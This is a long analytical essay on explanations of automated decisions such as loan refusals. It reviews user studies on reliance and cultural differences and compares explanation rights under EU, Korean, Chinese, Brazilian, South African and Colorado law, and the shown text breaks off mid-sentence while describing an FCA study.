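Satisfying explanations are sometimes useful too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments using puzzles with definite answers. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37 to 50 per cent. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 49 per cent, but made them more confident.

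The other two experiments gave different people different kinds of help, and the AI was wrong in four cases out of ten. One used visual puzzles and the other verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The table compares a language model's written explanation with a list of the probabilities the AI assigned to the possible answers.

| Task | Help given with the AI's answer | Clarity (out of 5) | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected it when it was wrong |
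|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Written explanation | 3.50 | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual | Probabilities | 4.42 | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Verbal | Written explanation | 4.40 | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Verbal | Probabilities | 3.74 | 55.0% | 35.0% |

In each task, people corrected more errors with the type of help they rated as clearer. The difference in corrections was not statistically significant for the visual puzzles, and each row represents only 20 people. But on the verbal questions, written explanations raised overall accuracy to 72.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for people who saw only the AI's answer. They also did better than explanations written by human experts.

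One likely reason is that a reader can compare an argument about a passage with the passage. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* described doing this when an explanation did not match the evidence. "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic," one wrote. Even so, people given written explanations in Cohen and colleagues' experiment failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

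People can also check explanations of driving decisions. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people in the United States videos of a simulated self-driving car. In different versions of each video, the car explained itself accurately, gave the wrong reason for what it was doing, or got both the action and the reason wrong. The car drove the same way in every version. Wrong explanations made people less satisfied and less confident in the car's driving, and larger errors had larger effects. Satisfaction tracked accuracy here because people who can see the road can tell whether, for example, a pedestrian is crossing it.

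A refused applicant will notice if the bank's letter gives her balance as $400 when she has $4,000, but she cannot check how much the balance counted in the decision. Her satisfaction is therefore some evidence that the facts in the letter are right, but almost none that the letter describes the model accurately. The bank's reviewer can check more of the facts because he can see the whole file, but he may not be able to see inside the model either.

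Designers could also try to show people an AI's weaknesses. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 Americans to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent. The average gap between participants' accuracy for Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 points when they decided alone to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the chart added. Daish and colleagues interpret this as a gain in fairness.

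That interpretation is doubtful because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time for both groups would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers had run a simulation and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter, but chance alone could produce a pattern very like the one they found.

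### Reliance on AI advice in different countries

It is still unclear whether people in some cultures are more easily satisfied by explanations that do not help them. The comparisons between countries that come closest to this question examine advice given without explanations.

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) compared 302 people in India with 351 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About three quarters of the OECD sample came from Europe. Participants played drone operators who had to save as many lives as possible in a rescue, or kill as few people as possible in an operation against terrorists. In each round they had 30 seconds to choose among three options, with advice from either a human expert or an AI. Some options offered a better expected result, and others a better chance of helping at least someone.

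The table gives average ratings from the researchers' statistical model. Responsibility runs from 1 (not at all responsible) to 7 (very responsible).

| | OECD | India |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the AI | 5.66 | 5.22 |
| Capability of the human expert | 5.14 | 5.46 |
| Responsibility of the AI | 2.60 | 4.49 |
| Responsibility of the human expert | 4.30 | 5.10 |
| Responsibility of the AI's programmer | 3.56 | 4.87 |

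OECD participants thought the AI was more capable than the human, while Indian participants leaned slightly toward the human. The groups differed most on responsibility, which Indians assigned much more readily to the AI and to the people who made and sold it. They were not shifting blame away from themselves, since both groups held themselves about equally responsible. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a collectivist culture spread responsibility over everyone who contributed to an outcome. If so, an Indian applicant might particularly want to know who built the system that refused her.

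These attitudes had little effect on what people did. In both samples, participants followed the AI's advice about as often as the human's. Based on the fitted model, each group rejected a little under half of all the advice it received. From a trust survey alone, one would have expected a cultural difference in reliance, but the players' choices showed none.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. The researchers recruited the two samples through different websites. The Indian participants were on average ten years older than the OECD sample, 24 per cent of them were women compared with 58 per cent, and 81 per cent had studied mathematics compared with 36 per cent. Adjusting for these characteristics did not remove the differences in trust and responsibility, but it cannot account for every difference between the two websites' users. More importantly for oversight, the choices had no clearly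 correct answer, so the experiment could measure how much participants relied on the advice but not whether they relied on it too much.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used advice that could be wrong. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Japan, Russia and the United States, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, participants usually received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answers. They did so 23 per cent of the time.

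The main analysis adjusts for country instead of comparing countries, but any such comparison would have to account for how familiar people are with AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers on its advice about 19 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 29 per cent among people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. Two countries could therefore differ in how much their citizens defer to AI because one adopted it earlier, and the difference could reverse a few years later.

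Language makes a clearer difference. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people trivia questions with the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and asked them to either rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were significantly more likely to rely on a hesitant answer in Japanese than in English.

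Japanese speakers use phrases that express uncertainty more often in ordinary conversation, so they treat these phrases as less of a warning. The AI models also used them more often in Japanese. When Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to express its certainty, 59 per cent of its expressions in Japanese were weak, compared with about 4 per cent in English. The extra caution did not necessarily protect Japanese users, because they discounted it. The models date from 2024, so their error rates are out of date, but the readers' habits are less likely to have changed.

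### Challenging an official decision

Relying on advice is different from contesting a decision that someone in authority has already made. No study seems to have compared whether people in different countries appeal automated decisions, or how explanations affect whether they do. The Indian research on AI authority suggests that some people would not think of appealing, but it had no comparison group.

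*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* reports an experiment in which 175 Japanese and American employees wrote to a boss to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. Without AI, the Japanese used more apologies and other softening phrases than the Americans. When given an AI draft, both groups moved towards its style, and they moved furthest when that style was foreign to them.

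Participants were told to disagree or refuse, so the results show how people word a challenge, not how willing they are to make one. The results still matter for appeals, because an applicant in Osaka who used an AI to draft her complaint might send something much blunter than she would have written herself and offend the official who read it.

### Should explanations match local taste?

Suppose research eventually confirmed Peters and Carman's hypothesis, and a bank gave Indian applicants and staff the externalist explanations they found most satisfying. Its customers might complain less, even about refusals that were wrong.

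An explanation that appeals to familiar roles and duties could make a bad decision seem reasonable. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites two findings that make this plausible. People's use of advice depends partly on how similar they feel to the adviser, and they examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The Japanese hedges show a related danger, because people may no longer take a phrase as a warning when it fits local custom perfectly.

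Nobody has directly tested the worry that people accept more wrong decisions when explanations match their culture's preferences. A test would need wrong decisions, participants from two or more cultures, and explanations that match or clash with what people in each culture prefer. Existing experiments support one premise of this worry, that a more satisfying explanation is not necessarily more useful.

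Defenders of tailoring can reply that an explanation only helps people who read it. A person who finds it alien may ignore it, and may then reject a correct output as readily as accept a wrong one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) says under-reliance can be just as harmful as over-reliance, and cites research in which under-reliance persisted even when models gave explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the system gives supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low.

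Experiments can't easily settle whether people ignore explanations they dislike, because participants usually have to look at whatever the researchers show them. Chae and colleagues' participants may have benefited from counterfactuals they did not much like, but a customer at home can throw a refusal letter away. The email experiment is weak evidence that people don't ignore what they dislike, since Japanese participants kept almost as much of the blunt drafts as of the apologetic ones. However, this may not apply to refusal letters, because they create work for the reader, while a draft email saves it.

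The best evidence for the reply comes from the Indian health workers who mistook marks on a picture for symptoms. But they misunderstood the explanations rather than finding them unsatisfying. Their case supports adapting the language, pictures and examples until people understand them, which is a different aim from raising satisfaction.

People need to understand an explanation to use it, but so far no experiment has shown that they also need to find it satisfying, and several have found that satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the explanation helps. Where the law requires human oversight, high satisfaction ratings from reviewers would not show that they can catch errors. A bank would have to count how many wrong refusals its reviewers overturn. For a Hindi-speaking applicant, it could translate the refusal letter into clear Hindi and use examples from Indian household budgets, while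 still giving the balance it had on record, the threshold it applied and the address for an appeal.

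## What do the laws of different countries require an explanation to contain?

In the European Union, South Korea, China, Brazil and South Africa, applicants have some legal right to know why a machine rejected them, and applicants in Colorado will have one from January 2027. A bank therefore cannot base its refusal letters only on what its customers like. These laws differ in who may ask for an explanation, what the bank must disclose, what form the explanation takes, and who must be able to understand it. They show what lawmakers chose to require, but they are not evidence of what people in these places find satisfying.

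### A ten-euro phone contract in Austria

The main right in the EU comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. If a decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave people a right to have an individual decision explained. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does.

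The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment and found her not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic, and the agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled against the agency, which had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided she already had enough information. The ruling in Luxembourg came more than five years after the federal court's.

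The information the agency gave CK also seemed to be untrue. It said her credit standing was very good, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If the real assessment differed from the one she had seen, the agency had to explain how it had reached the real result.

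An expert appointed by a Vienna court had proposed that CK receive much more, including her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she scored on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. She would also have received a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt this proposal. It held that a company cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the company must explain the model even if it is complicated.

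A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a general rule, gave trade secrets priority over access.

The judgment also gives cautious support to counterfactuals. The Court of Justice said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* had proposed something similar eight years earlier with the GDPR in mind. National courts may accept such an explanation, but the Court did not require every company to provide one. A bank that told the loan applicant she needed $14,000 might well satisfy a judge, even though, as Günther and colleagues showed, she could easily draw the wrong conclusions from that explanation.

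### What "meaningful" means in different languages

The GDPR is equally binding in 24 languages, and their words for "meaningful" differ slightly in meaning. The Court of Justice compared several versions.

| Language | Word used | What it stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | *nuttige* | Usefulness |
| Portuguese | *úteis* | Usefulness |
| Romanian | *pertinente* | Relevance |
| Spanish | *significativa* | Importance |
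| Polish | *istotne* | Importance |
| German | *aussagekräftig* | Being intelligible and having some value |
| English | meaningful | Being intelligible and having some value |

These differences could matter to an applicant, because useful information might be a counterfactual that tells her what to change, while important information might be the factor that counted most, even if she can't change it. The judges avoided the problem by treating the meanings as complementary, so an explanation in any member state should have all these qualities. They did not ask whether Dutch and Polish readers expect different things. The table does not show that they do, because the words were chosen by translators rather than applicants.

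The judgment does not settle whether an explanation has to be intelligible to CK herself or to people in general. EU data protection authorities had already addressed this question in transparency guidelines, revised in 2018, which set the standard as what an average member of the intended audience would understand. The guidelines also recommend a translation where a company targets speakers of another language, and suggest user panels and readability tests if it is unsure. An Austrian bank that advertised loans in Turkish would therefore have to consider writing its letter in Turkish, but the guidelines give it no reason to consider whether Turkish-speaking customers want a different kind of explanation.

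### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate provisions for the bank's staff and for the applicant. Articles 13 and 14 are for the staff and give the applicant nothing directly. Article 13 requires a high-risk AI system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The provider must also supply clear instructions, including any information that helps to explain the output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.

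Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

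Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it would help an applicant refused by a bank employee who relied on a score. But it applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already give her the same right.

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. For Annex III systems, the duties in Articles 13 and 14 now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the list of amendments skips from Article 77 to Article 95, so Article 86 keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

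The right already exists in law, but it may not yet bind anybody. Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which gives the systems in Annex III that status, is in one of the postponed sections.

The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date of 2 December 2027, the Act applies to its operators, including organisations such as banks that use it, only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every credit model in use today meets that condition, so on a literal reading no bank owes anyone an Article 86 explanation until then. A bank that installs a model this year and never significantly changes its design might never owe one.

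The preamble to the 2026 regulation extends this protection to later copies, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system can keep selling identical ones without additional obligations. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper by European civil society groups, objects that the delay gives companies a reason to put systems on the market before the deadline.

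There is an argument for a more generous reading. The preamble justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards are late and national authorities are not yet in place, but a bank needs neither to explain why it refused a loan. Lawmakers also could have postponed Article 86 by name but did not. No court seems to have ruled on the question, and an applicant who wants an explanation today would do better to rely on the GDPR. Another Court of Justice ruling, in the 2023 SCHUFA case, helps her because it treats a credit score as itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

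### South Korea, China, Brazil and South Africa

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), classes AI as "high-impact" if it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in certain areas, including judgments about individuals "such as employment and loan assessments". Article 3 sets out the general principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result. Article 34 makes this a duty for companies. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, summarises the duty as giving a "meaningful explanation" of the system's outcomes.

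Both articles limit the duty to what is technically possible, so a Korean bank with a very opaque model could argue that it had explained as much as anyone can. EU law is very different, because the Court of Justice refused to accept complexity as an excuse.

Older Korean laws are more specific. Since 2024, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. Its implementing decree requires a concise and meaningful explanation covering the result, the main types of personal data used, how those data influenced the decision, and the procedure. A list of feature weights in plain Korean would meet much of this requirement. Korea's credit information law also lets people ask how an automated credit assessment reached its result and submit information in their favour.

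Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a person can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made only by automated means. The article does not list what the explanation must contain. The law requires companies to use clear and easily understood language in privacy notices, but not in explanations of decisions. A Chinese bank could therefore give the applicant feature weights, a rule, or the purpose of the savings check.

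In Brazil, Article 20 of the general data protection law entitles people to request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, including those that define their credit profile. On request, the company must give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used. If it withholds this information as a trade secret, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. These provisions took effect in 2020. In December 2024, the Senate approved a wider AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would give people a specific right to an explanation of decisions by high-risk systems.

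South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, most of which took effect in July 2020, restricts fully automated decisions based on a profile of a person, and names creditworthiness as an example. Where section 71 allows such a decision under a contract, the company must let the person make representations about it and give them enough information about the "underlying logic" to do so. If a bank's explanation doesn't let a loan applicant tell what to dispute, the bank has arguably not met its duty, even if the applicant finds the explanation satisfying.

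### Colorado

Colorado repealed its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay that date.

The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and public services. When such a decision goes against someone, the organisation must send her a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's part in it within 30 days, even if she doesn't ask for one. This could matter a good deal where people treat a machine's output as beyond question, as many of the health workers in Uttar Pradesh did, because they might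 never ask.

The organisation's duty to give its reasons appears in the draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, and not in the statute itself. The draft is the most detailed of the texts compared here. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office planned to revise the draft in September, took comments until late October, and must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027.

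| Situation | What the draft would require the organisation to disclose |
|---|---|
| Any adverse outcome | The principal reasons, stated specifically |
| The system inferred something about the person | The inference and the personal data behind it |
| The system gave her a score | The score and the personal data behind it |
| One fact led to automatic refusal | That fact |
| Information was missing | What else the organisation would need |

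An organisation could not simply cite its "internal standards or policies". Naming the applicant's credit score and length of employment would be enough, even without saying whether each had counted for or against the applicant or what level would have been sufficient. Disclosures of automatic refusals give more detail. In one sample letter, an organisation refuses help with the cost of buying a home because the applicant's income is above a limit of $75,000. This states a rule and also works as a counterfactual, because the applicant can see how far her income is above the limit.

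Under the Colorado draft, an organisation would break the law if it could not explain how its system influenced a decision. This would give companies a reason not to use a model that nobody can explain, whereas the South Korean limit protects companies that use one.

Loan applicants would gain less than the draft suggests. A lender that already sends the refusal notice required by federal credit law would not have to describe the decision again, but would have to add information about the system and the applicant's rights. The federal rule, Regulation B, also requires specific principal reasons, but its official commentary says that lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender could lawfully tell the applicant with $4,000 that her balance was a reason without mentioning the $14,000.

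### How the laws compare

| Law | Who gets an explanation | What it must contain | Form | Whose understanding counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | People subject to fully automated decisions, on request | Procedure and principles actually applied, and which data the system used | Concise, intelligible, easily accessible | The person affected; an average member of the audience in official guidance |
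| EU, AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on most Annex III systems, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful | Not specified |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | People affected by AI | Main criteria and principles, as far as possible | Clear and meaningful | Not specified |
| China, Article 24 | People whose interests a decision affects in a major way, on request | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
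| Brazil, Article 20 | People subject to fully automated decisions, on request | Criteria and procedures | Clear and adequate | Not specified |
| South Africa, section 71 | People subject to certain fully automated profiling decisions | Enough of the underlying logic to make representations | Not specified | The person affected |
| Colorado, with the August draft | Everyone with an adverse outcome, without asking | The system's role, principal reasons, inferences and scores | Written, in plain language | The person who receives it |

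None of these laws specifies whether an explanation must be internalist or externalist. A bank could describe its "criteria" through the weights in its model or through its lending rules. Peters and Carman's hypothesis implies that many applicants in South Korea would prefer the rules, but either would satisfy Korean law. The Colorado draft comes closest to requiring both, because it covers inferences and scores, which come from inside the system, and any fact that leads to automatic refusal, which comes from the organisation's policy. It would also require the organisation to state the specific purpose for which it used the system. But a bank could meet that requirement by saying that it uses the software to assess loan applications, without explaining why it checks applicants' savings.

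### Technical standards

Laws use broad words such as "clear", and companies often turn to technical standards to learn what those words mean in practice. The EU planned to rely on such standards for the AI Act, and one of its official reasons for postponing the duties for high-risk systems is that the standards were late.

IEEE 7001, published in 2021 by an international engineering body, sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate levels for users and for groups such as accident investigators. At the middle levels, a user can ask the system why it did something, and then what it would do in a different situation. At the highest level, the system adapts its explanations to the user's needs. ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes methods of explaining machine learning and what different groups want from them. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*,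 published in 2021 by the US standards agency NIST, is guidance rather than a standard. One of its principles is that the intended audience should be able to understand an explanation, and it notes that people's knowledge, experience and psychology affect what they find meaningful.

All three documents acknowledge that audiences differ, but they mostly describe differences between roles, such as developer, user and regulator. None of them appears to require developers to test explanations on the population that a system affects, so a company could follow them while testing its explanations only on its own staff.

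ISO 24495-1, a 2023 standard on plain language rather than AI, comes closer by recommending that writers evaluate a document with its intended readers. It applies to letters of every kind, so a bank could use it for refusals. But it is voluntary, and a test with readers shows whether they can find, understand and use the information, not whether they would have preferred another type of reason.

The AI Act has a similar gap. Article 10 requires the data used to build a high-risk system to take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system. A bank in Romania therefore could not assume that a credit model trained on German borrowers would suit its customers. The Act has no matching rule for explanations, so the bank could reuse a translation of the explanation letter written for German borrowers.

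### Does any law set a cultural or linguistic standard?

None of the laws in the comparison mentions culture as something that affects whether an explanation is intelligible. Language appears more often. Colorado's statute requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with limited English. The August draft would require a company to write in the languages it normally does business in and the language it normally uses with the person concerned. A bank that serves everyone in English could apparently meet this part of the draft by sending a Vietnamese speaker a letter in English, though that might not satisfy the statute.

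The Colorado draft also contains the closest thing to a cultural standard. It would require communications to be understandable "considering the vulnerabilities or unique characteristics" of the recipient, which could arguably include cultural background. But the draft's only example is to use plain language and avoid jargon, which is the same advice for everyone. It is also unclear how a bank that sends thousands of letters would know what is unique about each recipient.

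Ordinary credit laws can be more exact than laws about AI. South Africa's National Credit Act of 2005 entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the dominant reason in writing if she asks, whether a person or a machine made the decision. She is also entitled to receive the documents the Act requires in an official language she understands, as far as this is reasonable given cost and the needs of the local population. The Act defines plain language as language that an ordinary consumer from the document's intended readers, with average literacy and minimal experience of credit, could be expected to understand. A researcher could test a letter on such people, but it would be hard to test whether a letter meets a standard like "meaningful".

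Borrowers in India have firmer rights over the language of a lender's letter than over the explanation of an algorithm's decision. The country's 2023 data protection act lets people read requests for consent in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution, but gives them no right to have an automated decision explained. The central bank's fair practices code for non-bank lenders has long required them to write to borrowers in the local language or another that the borrower understands.

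Even the South African definition concerns literacy and experience, not culture. This may be sensible, because the evidence for cultural preferences is weak. A literacy and language standard would have caught most of the problems that the health workers in Uttar Pradesh had with the jaundice app.

### Shared needs or borrowed wording?

The laws of distant countries use similar phrases, and the history of those phrases suggests that lawmakers borrowed them from earlier laws, not that people everywhere need the same things from an explanation. In 1978, France gave people a right to know and challenge the reasoning used in automated processing. The EU's data protection directive of 1995 included a right to know the "logic involved", and the GDPR kept those words. South Africa's act refers to the "underlying logic". Kenya's data protection regulations of 2021 require "meaningful information about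 the logic involved", exactly as the GDPR does.

The "clear and meaningful" explanation in South Korea's law also appears in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which was adopted about six months before the Korean parliament voted. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korean law as following the EU's act and Colorado's. The version of Colorado's law that existed when Korea passed its own never took effect. Colorado's draft also borrowed its objection to reasons such as "internal standards or policies" from Regulation B, which has applied that language to lenders for decades.

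Borrowed wording may still suit the country that adopts it. Kenyan officials may have copied the GDPR because they thought it met a need that Kenyans share, or because companies that trade with Europe already had to comply with it. But if lawmakers copied a phrase, its presence in ten countries is not ten separate pieces of evidence about what people need. Research with local applicants before drafting would be better evidence, but none of the laws compared here appears to rest on any. Colorado did invite public comments, though people who comment on draft regulations are probably unlike most people who are refused a flat.

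South Korea's law requires an explanation only as far as is technically feasible, Brazil's provides for an audit when a company claims a trade secret, and Colorado's gives a right to human review only where this is "commercially reasonable". Most of these differences between the laws concern how much a company has to do or reveal, and few concern what a reader in that country would understand.

Courts could still give the same words different meanings. A Kenyan judge deciding whether a lender's explanation was "meaningful" could follow the ruling in CK's case or ask how borrowers in Kenya understand the letter.

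## What should a global requirement fix, and what should it leave to local testing?

A lender with customers in Kenya and Austria must give applicants in both countries "meaningful" information, but neither country's law specifies what the explanation letter should look like. Lawmakers or an international standards body could settle this in at least four ways.

| Option | What every lender must do | What can vary |
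|---|---|---|
| One format everywhere | Use the same contents, order and layout | The language |
| Formats by country | Give an explanation | The type of explanation, chosen for each country |
| Layers | Give a short explanation, with more detail for those who want it | How much each person reads |
| Fixed outcome | Show that applicants can do something after reading, such as find and contest an error | The format |

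### One format everywhere

The best evidence for a standard format concerns choosing financial products, which is a different task from understanding a refusal. *Information Disclosure and Demand Elasticity of Financial Products* (2017) reports a laboratory experiment with low-income consumers in Mexico and Peru. Each participant was rewarded for picking the most suitable of five or ten products for an invented customer. People chose significantly better with a simplified, standard statement of key facts than with other formats, which included marketing materials that real customers had collected from banks. CGAP's summary of the research, *Improving How Customers Understand Financial Products*, says that 1,700 people took part and that the format mattered about three times as much as financial literacy.

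A standard letter would also be easy for a regulator to check, and nobody would get less information because of where they live. But a key facts statement works partly by making products easy to compare, and a refused applicant has only one letter, with nothing to compare it to. Mexico and Peru share a main language, so success in both is weak evidence about Kenya or South Korea.

A format built around one financial system may leave out what matters in another. *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (Effoduh, 2024) draws on interviews with 255 people, mostly in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. Many Kenyans save and borrow through a *chama*, an informal group whose members pay in regularly and share the pooled money. None of the credit tools Effoduh came across in sub-Saharan Africa could explain how a good record in a *chama* affected someone's creditworthiness.

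An applicant could learn from a letter that the model didn't count the *chama*, although the letter couldn't change that. A form with boxes only for bank balance and credit history would leave this out. Effoduh suggests that explanations also mention the financial culture in which developers trained the model.

### Formats adapted by country

*Whose responsibility?*, a 2026 review of African scholarship on responsible AI, reports that many scholars object to global frameworks that present principles such as transparency as universal. They argue that these principles often come from Western liberal thought. If they are right, a single worldwide format could impose Western values.

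In 2021, Mary Carman, who reviewed the XAI user studies with Peters, and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman asked whether AI researchers in Africa should adopt the principle of "explicability". *AI4People*, a European ethics framework, uses this word to mean both intelligibility (how the system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

Carman and Rosman point out in *Should we trust machines?* that critics in bioethics had already attacked respect for autonomy, a principle in the same framework as explicability, for neglecting communitarian values common across Africa. That was reason to be suspicious of explicability too. But Carman and Rosman concluded that explicability could support AI research that respects African interests and help with technical problems. In one of their examples, software that identifies buildings in images is likely to do badly where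 people build with unfamiliar materials, and an explanation of what the software relied on could expose the fault.

Their conclusion supports a shared principle but does not determine what format a loan letter should take. They also want Africans to help define the values behind AI ethics, which is a larger role than supplying data or translating a finished letter.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, rejects the principle for every country. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether a machine made it. He adds that an explanation is useful only if we already know which reasons are acceptable, and then we could write those reasons into ordinary software. The first point hardly affects loan refusals, which are serious enough to need reasons whoever makes them. The second is too strong, because an applicant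 can recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones.

Okolo proposes a way to adapt explanations based on the philosopher Richard Evanoff's intercultural ethics, in which people from different cultures negotiate shared rules for dealing with one another. A lender following Okolo's advice would design its letter with applicants in workshops and interviews, and study what accountability, fairness, privacy and trust mean to them. It would then test the letter in real conditions with help from local organisations. It would also have to consider its own power over the community, and how age, caste, gender and religion give some members power over others. If husbands did all the talking in a focus group, for example, the lender would learn little about what their wives needed.

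Because this is a negotiation, a lender could not look up a country's preferences in a table. But Okolo gives no rule for what to do when local groups disagree, and leaves new measures of success to later research. She also warns that adding explanations to a flawed system can worsen its harms, and says developers should consider solutions that do not use AI.

Choosing a format for each country could stereotype its people. *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* warns against treating African ethics as a single outlook, because writers usually present African ideas as uniform and collective. Average preferences can also mislead. In the earlier worked example, most people in the more collectivist country still preferred the internalist explanation.

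Defenders of adaptation can reply that a uniform letter also stereotypes people, by treating the Western participants in user studies as typical of everyone. That is a good reason to test the uniform letter outside the West, but it does not show that national letters would be better. A stronger reply is that lenders can adapt the letter to difficulties local applicants actually had, without any theory of national character.

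Adaptation could also leave some people with less information. Suppose a regulator decided that its citizens preferred to hear the purpose of the savings check, and let banks omit the $14,000 threshold. Applicants there would know less than people refused by the same model elsewhere. To prevent this, every country could require the same minimum facts and allow only additions. Additions can still do harm if they distract the applicant from the fact she needs.

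### Layered explanations

Layered explanations let each person decide how much to read, so the lender does not have to guess from their nationality. The first layer might state the main reason for the decision and how to appeal. Further layers could give the feature weights, the rule, similar cases and the purpose of the check. Effoduh similarly wants people to be able to customise explanations, including by choosing their own dialect, and doubts that a single standard explanation will satisfy many people.

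People often choose more detail when they can see what it offers. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested explanations that describe a change that would not have altered the decision. For example, a lender might say, "Even if you had asked for $1,000 less, we would have refused you." A longer version added a second, hidden factor that helped to explain why. Participants saw both versions and picked the one they thought more useful to the customer. For refused loans, they chose the longer version 80 per cent of the time.

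These participants saw both versions, but a refused applicant who sees only the top layer may never discover that the next one would have helped her. Layers also work better on a website than in a letter, and are little use to someone who reads with difficulty or borrows a relative's phone. A lender could even hide an awkward fact, such as an inference it has made about the applicant, in a lower layer that few people would open.

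People don't necessarily choose the layer of explanation that helps them most, since more detail can make them more confident and less accurate. Layered explanations are therefore safest if the top layer contains everything an applicant needs to contest the decision.

### A fixed outcome with the format left open

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, judged explanations by whether people could catch mistakes. The study, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asked 8,860 UK adults to accept or challenge five invented credit card decisions and paid them for correct answers. Two decisions were correct, and three were wrongful refusals:

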